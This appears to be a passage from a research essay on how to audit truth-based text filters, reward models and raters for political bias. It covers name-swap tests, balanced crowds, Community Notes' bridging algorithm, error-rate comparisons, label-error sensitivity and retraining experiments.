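To separate accuracy from politics, the test statements should vary both independently. For example:

| | Helps the left | Helps the right |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | In 2019, the richest 1% of Americans held more than a quarter of household wealth. | In 2019, the top 1% of American earners paid more than a quarter of federal income tax. |
| False | In 2019, the richest 1% of Americans held more than three quarters of household wealth. | In 2019, the top 1% of American earners paid more than three quarters of federal income tax. |

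With a few hundred such sets, researchers could estimate how much a reward model adds to a statement's score for being accurate (*b*) and how much for being left-leaning (*c*). In a simple model, the overall gap is:

left's average score − right's average score = b × (difference in share accurate) + c

A gap of 0.05 could arise because *b* is 1 and the left's statements are accurate five percentage points more often, or because *c* is 0.05 and accuracy plays no part. TwinViews measures only the total gap. The experiment should also include value statements, for which accuracy can't matter, and people on the left and right should check that the wording is equally strong.

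The explanations then make different predictions:

| Cause of the lean | Equally accurate claims | Value statements | A different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left's statements are more accurate | No lean | No lean | Little change |
| Pretraining links factual style with the left | Left scores higher | Left scores higher | Lean changes |
| TwinViews is unevenly written | No lean once wording matches | No lean once wording matches | Lean on TwinViews remains |
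| Models learn quirks of the truth data | Lean depends on the truth data | Lean depends on the truth data | Lean may change, especially with size |

Several causes could operate at once, so researchers should vary the base model and the truth data separately. They could also train some reward models to prefer formal true sentences over casual true ones. If those models leaned left as well, a preference for factual style would be a better explanation than a preference for truth. To test the role of pretraining more directly, researchers could train copies of one base model on extra text in which factual writing favours the left, the right or neither, then give every copy the same truth training.

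*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) offers a useful method for studying the later stages of training. It tested whether a poster's job affects a language model's verdict on a claim, and compared two chat models built on the same Llama base. An open training recipe called Tülu 3 made the model slightly more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job, but Meta's own training didn't. Training after pretraining can therefore also affect a model's verdicts, although this effect was below one percentage point.

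They also measured how much training changed the model's reactions to irrelevant details, such as the poster's star sign, and counted an effect of the job only if it exceeded this drift. A political study could use pairs of harmless preferences, such as tea and coffee, as a similar baseline. They then tested each training stage of another model, OLMo-2 32B, separately and found that the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Researchers could do the same for politics with Olmo 3, since its developers released every stage.

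Computing time shouldn't be an obstacle for small models, since Fulay and colleagues estimate that all their training runs took about 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Finding enough political claims that both sides accept as true or false would be harder.

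## Can true and false be labelled in a way both sides accept?

An auditor who wants to separate accuracy from slant needs political claims already labelled true or false, and anyone who distrusts the labels can dismiss the audit. Conservatives who think fact-checkers lean left have little reason to accept a test that relies on them. An auditor could instead ask a panel split evenly between the parties, ask only the side that expects to lose, accept only verdicts shared by people who usually disagree, or wait for an official record. These methods all reduce one-sided error, but they leave many claims unlabelled or open to other mistakes.

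### Balanced crowds

A balanced crowd is a panel of laypeople with equal numbers from each political side. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested such crowds on 207 news articles from Facebook, whose systems had favoured articles that looked suspicious, spread widely, or concerned civic topics or health. Three professional fact-checkers read and researched every article. The 1,128 laypeople, all Americans, each judged 20 articles, taking about 36 seconds per article. Half saw only the headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's web address.

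Everyone rated the articles on seven scales, including how true, reliable and unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings into one score. They then drew equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at random for each article, and repeated this 1,000 times for each crowd size.

The three fact-checkers' scores correlated with each other at only 0.62, and all three chose the same verdict for 49% of the articles. Ratings from a crowd of eight that saw the publisher correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower. With a crowd of 22, the correlation was 0.66. A crowd of 26 rated a true article higher than one that wasn't true 86% of the time. On articles the fact-checkers had disagreed on, this fell to between 74% and 78%.

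The comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it was. Averaging three fact-checkers' ratings cancels some of their individual mistakes, so the average is easier to match than a single fact-checker's ratings. If three fact-checkers correlate with one another at 0.62, an equally good fourth would correlate with their average at about 0.72 (0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3)). The crowd of 22 was therefore a little worse than one more professional, though much cheaper, since a crowd of ten cost about 90 cents per article.

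Crowds of Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than crowds of Republicans did, but not significantly more than balanced crowds, which had equal numbers of each. Democrats may have been more accurate, or they may have shared the fact-checkers' bias, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone. Still, it is reassuring that balanced crowds rank articles in roughly the same order as the fact-checkers.

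Balancing a crowd cancels bias only if the two sides' biases are equally strong. Suppose a claim that helps the left deserves a score of 4 out of 7. If Democrats give it 5 and Republicans give it 3, the average is right. If Democrats give it 6 and Republicans still give it 3, the average is 4.5. As Allen and colleagues acknowledge, the method suits a country with two parties of similar size. With six parties, somebody has to decide how many places on the panel each gets.

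### Letting one side judge alone

An auditor can use only right-leaning judges to test whether left-wing bias among labellers explains why the right appears to publish more falsehoods. If these judges also find more falsehoods on the right, that bias can't explain the difference. Mosleh and colleagues' study of shared links still found a partisan gap when it used only right-leaning judges.

The test is informative only when the difference between the two sides remains under one-sided labels. Suppose that 5% of left-leaning pages and 15% of right-leaning pages are false. A Republican panel recognises 80% of the false left-leaning pages but only 50% of the false right-leaning ones. It also wrongly rejects 10% of the accurate left-leaning pages and 5% of the accurate right-leaning ones. The panel will then label 13.5% of left-leaning pages and 11.75% of right-leaning pages as false, even though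 the true rate is three times as high on the right. One-sided labels are therefore useful as a stress test but make poor reference labels.

If the test is repeated with a Democratic panel, and each panel errs only in its own side's favour, the true difference lies between the two results. But the panels could share other mistakes, and a critic might object that Republicans who take online surveys are unusually moderate.

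### The bridging algorithm behind Community Notes

X's Community Notes, introduced earlier, provide labels on a much larger scale. By October 2026, users had written 3.1 million notes and rated them 235 million times, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*. The bridging algorithm doesn't know anyone's party. As Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain, it predicts each rating, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", with this formula:

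rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The rater term measures how generously a person rates notes in general. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the algorithm estimates from who approves of which notes, and in practice raters' numbers correspond closely to left and right. If a rater's and a note's viewpoints have the same sign, their product is positive and the algorithm predicts a higher rating. The note term is the approval that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains. In the 2022 version, a note needed a note term of at least 0.40 to appear under the post.

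Suppose 80 left-leaning raters (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (viewpoint +1) judge two notes. The overall mean is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous.

| Note | Helpful to left-leaning raters | Helpful to right-leaning raters | Helpful overall | Note viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 100% | 20% | 84% | −0.4 | 0.30 |

For note B, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.30 + 0.4 = 1.0 for left-leaning raters and 0.3 + 0.30 − 0.4 = 0.2 for right-leaning ones, which matches their ratings. Only note A reaches 0.40. Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", would have chosen note B instead. Bridging thus prevents the larger group from getting its preferred note chosen just because it has more raters.

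The real algorithm also penalises large values, and it penalises the note term five times as heavily as viewpoints. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can, and a note gets a high note term only if people with varied viewpoints support it. As a side effect, notes with few ratings tend to score low.

In a survey of Twitter users, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw highly scored notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with about half of Republicans, so notes that the algorithm scores highly don't necessarily satisfy both sides equally.

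The 2022 version also ignored raters whose early ratings had matched the eventual verdict less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar rule for note writers, this removed about half of all raters. The rater rule keeps out careless and malicious people, but it could also exclude someone who is often right when the majority is wrong.

### Corrections that are true but divisive

Most Community Notes on X never appear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that only 10.0% of 437,396 notes appeared and that 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings arrived, so about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) found in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* that only 11.5% of 1.8 million notes had received a verdict either way.

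Many of the rest are probably poor or unnecessary, but a correct note can also fail. Note B above might correct a false claim that most right-leaning raters believe. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that bridging can "quash fact-checks on politically-sensitive claims". Citing good sources doesn't necessarily help, since *Request a Note* (2025) found that notes citing high-quality sites received more polarised ratings.

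Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts in the period that Renault and colleagues studied, and only 13 earned a "helpful" rating. Perhaps Biden's posts were mostly accurate and his opponents wrote bad notes, or perhaps some of the notes were right and his supporters voted them down. The algorithm would reject the notes in either case.

These losses could fall unequally on the two sides. Suppose raters defend 60% of the right's false claims and 20% of the left's, and the algorithm rejects every correction of a claim that one side defends. Even if volunteers wrote perfect notes on every false claim, only 40% of the right's false claims would be labelled false, compared with 80% of the left's. The reverse could happen too. Chuai and his co-authors found that notes were more likely to disappear from posts by left-leaning authors, and that notes in general disappeared in substantial part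 because people who usually disagreed with the note's writer rated them negatively. If the lost notes were accurate, an auditor who used only the surviving ones would undercount the left's false claims.

Community Notes also produces no "accurate" labels. Contributors can write a note confirming that a post is not misleading, but X won't display it. Wack and Warren collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check, and 84.4% of them had no note. An auditor can't treat those posts as accurate, because contributors may never have checked many of them. Without a separate set of accurate posts, the auditor can't calculate how often a filter wrongly removes accurate text.

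### Notes and verdicts by AI

AI might make correct notes more acceptable by wording them better. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested this on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Their system used Grok to gather evidence and GPT-5-mini to write 1,614 notes. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, and grouped raters by the viewpoints X's algorithm had estimated for them.

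| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, but the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning raters was about six points for AI notes, compared with less than one for human notes. The AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes more often, which right-leaning raters may trust less. The comparison is imperfect because human writers had covered only about half of the posts.

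X's own AI writer supplied 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). One of its models learned from notes that people had found helpful. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to be rated helpful, and delete published notes after a few bad ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it also creates an incentive to avoid corrections that are true but divisive. The paper's evaluation compares results by topic, not by political side, so it can't show whether one side's falsehoods now go uncorrected more often.

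An auditor could also ask an AI model whether a claim is true. *@Grok Is This True?* examined 1.67 million requests to two AI bots, Grok and Perplexity, from February to September 2025. Users who asked Grok were more often Republican and those who asked Perplexity were more often Democratic, but both bots rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats'. A quirk of one company's model is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though the two models could share a bias from similar training text.

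The bots also often differed from each other. They gave the same verdict on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Professional fact-checkers weren't much more consistent. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, according to Wack and Warren. Newer models may do better.

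### Claims that records can settle

Some disputes end when an institution publishes a result. The auditor writes down a claim, the record that will settle it and the date, ideally before anyone knows the answer. "Unemployment will exceed 6% next December" can be labelled true or false once the official figure is published. An election count can settle who won a district, and a court may establish whether a company paid a bribe. Opponents need to agree only on which record to use. Waiting for the outcome also meets Uscinski and Butler's objection to fact-checkers rating predictions before the outcome is known.

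This method suits training data because much of the text is old. The web pages behind Olmo 3 date back to 2013, so many of the forecasts in them can now be checked. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance wasn't wrong just because it happened, but with enough such forecasts, an auditor can check whether the events happened about 30% of the time.

Most political claims don't come with a date and a measurable outcome. Employment records show how many jobs existed after a tax cut, but not how many there would have been without it. Courts hear only the cases that somebody brings, and an acquittal means only that prosecutors didn't prove guilt, so the accusation may still be true. Agencies also revise official figures. In August 2024, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there had been 818,000 fewer jobs that March than it had reported.

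Both sides also have to trust the record, but many Republicans rejected the certified result of the 2020 election. Coverage may be lopsided too, as it was with the filter that checked only vaccine claims, because false vote counts are easier to catch with records than false claims about what causes crime.

### Does agreement show that a claim is true?

Balanced crowds and bridging both rely on agreement, and people can agree on something false. In early 2003, many leaders of both main US parties believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A politically balanced crowd might well have labelled as false the articles that denied this. Many of those articles came from the anti-war left, so the errors would have fallen mostly on one side.

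Defenders can reply that an audit for slant mainly needs labels that don't favour a side. The removal-gap formula implies that if labels are better than chance and have the same error rates on both sides, they make a base-rate difference look smaller but don't create or reverse one. This reply is good when Democrats and Republicans disagree with each other and their biases roughly cancel, but much weaker when the mainstream of both parties disagrees with outsiders, as it did over Iraq.

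Acceptance also depends on how a verdict is presented. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans social media posts with different kinds of fact-check. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for an unexplained warning from experts, 0.57 for an unexplained warning from other users, and 0.63 for a community note that explained the problem. Among Trump supporters, however, replacing an expert warning with a note raised trust by only 0.023 when the misleading post suited their politics. Auditors should therefore publish the evidence behind each label, but some people will still reject labels they dislike.

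Auditors can use records to check the other methods. Suppose a balanced crowd judges a few hundred claims that records have already settled, and it wrongly rejects 10% of the accurate right-leaning claims but 4% of the accurate left-leaning ones. The auditor can then estimate the crowd's label bias and allow for it elsewhere. That estimate may be too low for unsettled claims, because they are often harder to judge and because raters may already know how the settled ones turned out.

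## How can a filter or rater be tested for unequal treatment?

An auditor who has claims labelled true or false, even imperfectly, can run several tests. The simplest is to give a filter or rater the same claim twice, attributed to opposite sides, and check whether the decision changes. This can't detect a filter that ignores names but penalises one side's vocabulary, so the auditor also has to compare error rates between the sides on real text and work out whether mistakes in the labels could explain any difference.

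### Swapping the name and keeping the claim

To run a paired test, an auditor collects texts that name a party, speaker or outlet and copies each one, swapping in a counterpart from the other side. The filter judges both versions, and the auditor counts the pairs in which it removed only one. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs it removes only the Republican version 30 times and only the Democratic version 12 times. If party made no difference, the 42 mismatches should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The filter therefore removes the Republican versions 1.8 percentage points more often. For a reward model, the auditor compares the two versions' average scores instead.

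The test compares each text with a copy in which the name is swapped, so differences in how the two sides write can't explain the result. It isolates the effect of the name, provided the swap changes nothing else that should matter.

A test of filters could use the same controls as *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven language models 5,600 pairs of prompts about hypothetical violations of international law. Each pair swapped the aggressor and the target country but kept the same date, place names and facts. Another model scored how inconsistent the two answers were, from 0 to 15.

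Two long answers always differ somewhat, so the researchers used fictional countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, as a baseline. Every model was less consistent about countries in conflict or tension than about these controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The researchers also reworded only the opening sentence of some prompts, without swapping countries. Swapping countries produced more inconsistency than rewording did, by 1.24 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 points for the controls. An auditor of a political filter could get similar baselines by swapping two invented parties or changing a speaker's middle initial.

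Abboud and colleagues also hid the country names from the judging model, in case it favoured some countries, and found that its scores barely changed. They counted one-sided refusals as unequal treatment too. One model, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the scenario as false or implausible for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs. If a rater may skip items, an auditor should count the skips for each side separately.

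The results of swapping outlet names are harder to interpret. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on articles about 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, though smaller models had weaker preferences. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models picked, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to help.

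Comparing ratings made with the outlet's name hidden and shown separates a preference for the outlet from a preference for the text. But an outlet's name is also evidence about accuracy, so a rater may reasonably trust a news agency more than an unknown blog. To detect unequal treatment, an auditor should swap outlets with similar reliability ratings, and repeat the test with a second set of reliability ratings in case the first is slanted. The claims should also be equally believable. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) used conflicting but equally plausible facts so that only the credibility of the source differed.

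### When a swap changes the truth

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied how swapping words such as "gay" and "straight" changes a toxicity filter's scores. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, which is clearly a mistake. But "That's so gay" is often an insult, unlike "That's so straight", so those two shouldn't get the same score. The researchers call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. To avoid most of them, they focused on comments that people had labelled non-toxic, where a swap is less likely to change the right answer.

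With political claims, a swap can turn a true statement into a false one:

| Original | Swapped version | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election. | Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election. | No, because only the first is true |
| The US federal debt rose while Barack Obama was president. | The US federal debt rose during Donald Trump's first term. | Yes, because both are true |
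| A Republican senator proposed a national ban on abortion. | A Democratic senator proposed a national ban on abortion. | No, because the second is much less plausible |
| An invented Republican councillor said that US unemployment was below 4% in 2019. | An invented Democratic councillor said the same. | Yes, because the claim is true whoever makes it |

The safest rule is to check both versions separately against records and keep only pairs with the same verdict. Attributing a real quotation to somebody else makes the attribution false, and using invented speakers avoids this problem. A rater may still find some positions odd coming from an invented speaker's party, so claims that neither party is known for are better.

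Obscure research findings are a useful source of such claims. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* drew on academic journals for 20 politically charged results that few people were likely to know, and reversed half of them to create false statements. If the rater is a language model, the findings should be newer than its training data, or it may remember the answers.

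Names are the most visible sign of a text's political side, but vocabulary is another. "Pro-life" and "anti-abortion" describe the same position, and a filter could respond to these words even if it doesn't respond to party names. An auditor could have a language model rewrite each text in the other side's vocabulary, but the rewriting may also make the text more polished. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem by rewriting each answer twice. They first added a feature such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it, and compared the two rewritten versions so that both had whatever polish rewriting adds. They were studying style, but an auditor could apply the same method to political vocabulary.

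Passing a paired test doesn't guarantee equal error rates, or the reverse, as Garg and colleagues point out.

### Comparing error rates by side

To compare error rates, an auditor first draws political pages at random from the text before filtering, much as Clemm von Hohenberg sampled news items. People who haven't seen the filter's decisions should then label which pages are accurate, so that the auditor can compare the filter's false positive rates for the two sides.

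The two samples should cover the same topics in the same proportions. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 2% of accurate pages about climate and 10% of accurate pages about elections, whichever side they come from. If 70% of the left's pages and 30% of the right's concern climate, and the rest concern elections, the overall false positive rates are 4.4% and 7.6%. Matching topics removes this difference, but it also hides any slant in how harshly the filter treats different topics, so the auditor should report both the matched and unmatched figures.

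The number of pages needed depends on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. Suppose the true false positive rates are 5% for the left and 7% for the right. The standard formula gives the number of accurate pages per side:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the gap (the audit's "power") at 80%. If 5% of left-leaning pages and 15% of right-leaning pages are false, auditors need to label about 2,300 left-leaning and 2,600 right-leaning pages to get 2,200 accurate ones from each side.

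That sample is much less informative about missed falsehoods because it contains only about 120 false left-leaning pages and 390 false right-leaning ones. If the true positive rate is around 80%, the audit could reliably detect a gap in that rate between left-leaning and right-leaning pages only if the gap were about 12 points or more.

The formula also assumes that pages are independent, but a filter that rejects one page from a site will often reject the others. With ten pages per site and a correlation of 0.1 between the filter's decisions on them, the auditor would need 1.9 times as many pages, or about 4,200 per side. Taking only one page from each site avoids this increase.

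Failing to find a gap is weak evidence of neutrality if the sample is small. If both rates are really 5%, showing that the gap is less than two percentage points takes about 2,000 accurate pages per side, and showing that it is less than one point takes about 8,100.

### How many wrong labels would erase the gap?

Suppose the audit finds the expected 5% and 7%. A sceptic could reply that some right-leaning pages labelled accurate are really false, and that the filter was right to remove them. If *m* is the share of such pages, *f* the true false positive rate and *t* the true positive rate, then:

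observed removal rate = (1 − m)·f + m·t

Assume for now that the left's labels are correct and that the filter catches 80% of false text. For the gap to vanish, *f* for the right must also be 5%:

0.07 = (1 − m) × 0.05 + m × 0.80, and therefore m = 0.02 / 0.75 ≈ 2.7%

So the finding depends on about 59 of the 2,200 right-leaning pages. If 15% of right-leaning pages are false, labellers would produce that many wrong labels by missing only about one in six of the false pages. That error rate is realistic, given how often professional fact-checkers disagree.

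Labellers probably make mistakes about left-leaning pages too, which makes the sceptic's explanation harder to sustain. Write *o* for each side's observed removal rate. If the filter catches the same share of mislabelled pages on both sides, the gap vanishes when:

(1 − m_R) / (1 − m_L) = (t − o_R) / (t − o_L)

The right-hand side of the equation is 0.73/0.75. If 2% of the left-leaning pages labelled accurate are actually false, then 4.6% of the right-leaning pages labelled accurate would have to be false. If labellers make the same number of these mistakes for left and right, the gap barely changes.

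An auditor may not know *t* for mislabelled pages, which are probably harder to judge than obvious hoaxes. Fogliato and colleagues derived limits that don't depend on it in their work on risk scores. In the notation used here:

(o − m) / (1 − m) ≤ f ≤ o / (1 − m)

The lower limit applies if the filter removed every mislabelled page, and the upper limit if it removed none. With *m* = 1%, the right's actual false positive rate is between 6.1% and 7.1%, so a gap of at least 1.1 points remains. In the worst case, *m* = 2.1% would erase the gap.

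The auditor can estimate *m* by choosing 300 of the right-leaning "accurate" pages at random and checking them much more thoroughly. If none is false, *m* is probably below 1%, because a higher share would produce at least one false page about 95% of the time.

A conservative critic is more likely to suspect the opposite mistake, that labellers called accurate right-leaning pages false. Fogliato and colleagues rule out the equivalent in their main analysis by assuming that police make no false arrests. An auditor of political text can't assume that labellers never make this mistake. Suppose the filter seems to have a false positive rate of 5% on both sides. Among 1,000 right-leaning pages, labellers called 850 accurate and 150 false, but 20 of those 150 are actually accurate, and the filter removed 16 of the 20. The right's true false positive rate is then (0.05 × 850 + 16) / 870, or 6.7%.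 The audit missed the gap because the labellers and the filter made the same mistake on those 16 pages, so their removal counted as correct. The auditor should therefore also recheck some pages labelled false.

### Do raters diverge only on political items?

Comparing raters raises a problem familiar to exam designers. If two groups of students perform differently on a question, the question might be unfair, or one group might know more. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people from different groups who have about the same knowledge perform differently on a question. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, stress that analysts should "compare the comparable".

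*A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) describes how the Educational Testing Service in the US looks for differential item functioning (DIF). Analysts match people by total score and compare the matched groups on each question. Because the total could include unfair questions, they remove any that look suspicious and match people again.

To adapt this to raters, an auditor has left-leaning and right-leaning raters judge the same neutral items, such as claims about chemistry or sport, and then compares raters who were equally strict on those items. Suppose that among these raters, 40% on the left and 25% on the right call a claim about election fraud inaccurate. The odds are 0.67 and 0.33, so the odds ratio is 2. If the result is also statistically clear, it would fall into the testing service's most serious category, which starts at an odds ratio of about 1.9.

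With many raters and items, a statistical model can do the matching. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, applied one to about 50,000 social media comments rated for hate speech. With an extra term for political side, its formula would be roughly:

log odds of a higher rating = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for that rating − adjustment for rater and target

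The last term is zero if a rater treats all targets alike. The researchers found that raters judged comments about their own racial group more severely, even after the model accounted for how hateful the comments were. An auditor could run the same test with political parties in place of racial groups.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used the same approach to compare nine language models with human raters. Of 126 combinations of a model and a target group, 82 differed significantly from what the human scale predicted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected. Human raters have biases of their own, so these differences are not necessarily errors by the models. Four models also flagged significantly less when the researchers reversed the order of the questions, so an auditor should vary the order.

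Political divergence between matched raters doesn't prove unequal treatment either. Zieky gives the example of a breast cancer question in a nursing exam. Women may find it easier than equally qualified men do, but the question is fair because every nurse should know the answer. Likewise, right-leaning raters may know more about gun law and left-leaning raters more about renewable energy, and matching raters on their knowledge of chemistry doesn't account for that.

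If the auditor knows which claims are true, signal detection theory can separate knowledge from leniency. Suppose a group of raters says "true" to 80% of true statements and 40% of false ones that help the left. For statements that help the right, the figures are 60% and 20%. Ability to tell true from false is:

ability = z(share of true statements called true) − z(share of false statements called true)

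Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The answer is about 1.09 for both kinds of statement (0.84 + 0.25 and 0.25 + 0.84). The raters are equally good at telling true statements from false ones whichever side they favour, but they are more willing to believe statements that favour the left.

In practice, leniency seems to be the larger problem. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found that when politicians' statements suited people's own politics, people were much more inclined to call them true (an effect of about 0.66) but only slightly better at telling true from false (about 0.08).

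Auditors should expect to find some differential item functioning (DIF) almost everywhere. *Registered Report: Testing Ideological Asymmetries in Measurement Invariance* tested psychological questionnaires from the United States and the Netherlands for it. Most questionnaires had some, affecting up to 92% of the questions, but correcting for it didn't always change the conclusions. An auditor should therefore recalculate a panel's final labels without the suspect items before dismissing its raters.

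### Why mediation analysis can mislead

Mediation analysis divides the effect of political side on removal into an indirect part, which works through accuracy, and a direct part. The direct part measures unequal treatment only if no unmeasured factor affects both accuracy and removal. Professional editing is one factor that could easily affect both.

Consider a filter that responds only to whether a page has been professionally edited:

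| Pages | Number | Accurate | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning, edited | 500 | 95% | 2% |
| Left-leaning, unedited | 500 | 90% | 20% |
| Right-leaning, edited | 500 | 95% | 2% |
| Right-leaning, unedited | 500 | 60% | 20% |

The filter responds to neither politics nor accuracy, and it removes 11% of each side's pages. Among accurate pages, however, it removes 10.8% of the left's and 9.0% of the right's, because accurate pages on the right are more likely to be edited than accurate pages on the left. An analyst who doesn't know about the editing would wrongly conclude that the filter has a direct bias against accurate left-leaning pages and that the right's higher rate of falsehood offsets it.

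If the auditor records which pages are edited, the gap disappears when edited and unedited pages are examined separately. Without that record, the auditor can't detect the mistake from the rest of the data. Unequal false positive rates can mislead in the same way.

The analysis is safer when researchers can set the intermediate factor themselves. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tried this by finding the neurons in reward models whose activity most closely tracked features such as length, and setting those neurons to a constant value. Any remaining difference between two answers' scores should then come from something other than those features.

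Even this works only if the researchers have found the right neurons. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, the method raised one reward model's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0%, while subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1%. An auditor trying to hold factual accuracy constant inside a model would have a harder task, because factual accuracy is much harder to measure than length. Writing test claims that vary truth and political side separately is more reliable, since the auditor controls both.

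### Retraining with and without the filter

The tests so far measure how a filter treats pages, but a developer may care more about how it affects the finished model. Researchers can test this by training small models on differently filtered versions of the same text. Ceron and colleagues found that models' political positions correlate with those in their training data, but only an experiment can show how much a particular filter changes a model's positions.

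A useful experiment would have four versions of the training text:

- the unfiltered text
- the filtered text
- the unfiltered text with the same number of pages from each topic removed at random
- the text after an adjusted filter that uses a different cutoff for each side, so that both lose the same share

The random version shows the effect of having less text. The adjusted version helps show whether the filter's removal gap was useful. If it produces an equally accurate model with a smaller political shift, the gap wasn't needed for accuracy. If the model becomes less accurate, the gap was helping accuracy.

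Researchers should score factual accuracy and political stance separately. They should measure accuracy on claims that can be checked against records, half helping one side and half the other, and stance on questions about values. They should also report accuracy separately for each side's claims, because an average could hide unequal treatment. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) gave copies of one model extra training on left-leaning or right-leaning text and then trained them to detect misinformation. The left-trained models were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and missed more from left-leaning media, while the right-trained models did the reverse.

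Longpre and colleagues found that models trained without toxic text were worse at identifying toxicity. A model that has seen few false claims might similarly be worse at recognising them.

Training runs that differ only in their random starting points give slightly different models, so one run of each version isn't enough. If such runs typically differ from their average by two points on a stance scale and the filter shifts stance by three, detecting the shift would take about eight runs of each version. *DataDecide* (2025) used small models to choose between training datasets, and its training runs took about 820,000 hours in total on H100 graphics processors. An audit of one filter would need far fewer runs but would still cost much more than labelling a few thousand pages.

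Later training may erase the difference a filter makes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out text about AI, and the gap between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data largely disappeared after the later stages of training. The result may be different for political text, so researchers should test the models both before and after those stages.

A political shift also isn't proof of unequal treatment, since a difference in base rates could produce one even with a perfect filter.

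### A combined audit

An auditor could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, record the filter's version and cutoff, the text it applies to, how pages will be assigned to a side, and the largest gap that would count as negligible.
2. Sample political pages at random from the unfiltered text, with the same topics for each side and one page per site. Have a politically balanced group label them for accuracy without seeing the filter's decisions.
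3. Run paired tests on parties, speakers and equally reliable outlets. Use only claims whose truth survives the swap, and include meaningless edits as a baseline.
4. Compare false positive and true positive rates by side, first overall and then among pages with similar editing and style.
5. Calculate how many wrong labels would erase or create a gap, and recheck a random sample of pages labelled accurate and of pages labelled false.
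6. If people or models rated the text, compare raters from the two sides who agree on neutral items. Check any disagreement against claims that records have settled.
7. If a gap remains and could affect the finished model, retrain small models with and without the filter.

The auditor should repeat the less demanding steps whenever the filter or rater changes, because an audit of one model version is weak evidence about the next. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested language models as essay markers and compared five pairs of model versions. In every pair, the two versions differed in strictness by more than chance would explain, in one case by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

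| Test | Counts for neutrality | Counts against neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | Swaps change decisions equally often in both directions | The filter removes one side's version more often, though both are equally true |
| Error rates | The gap is reliably smaller than the limit set in advance | One side loses more accurate pages, even among pages with similar style |
| Label check | Realistic label errors could not hide a substantial gap | Realistic label errors could not explain the gap |
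| Raters | Matched raters agree, or differ only where one side knows more | Raters accept weaker claims when these help their side |
| Retraining | A political shift comes with better accuracy, which the adjusted filter loses | The adjusted filter is just as accurate and shifts the model less |

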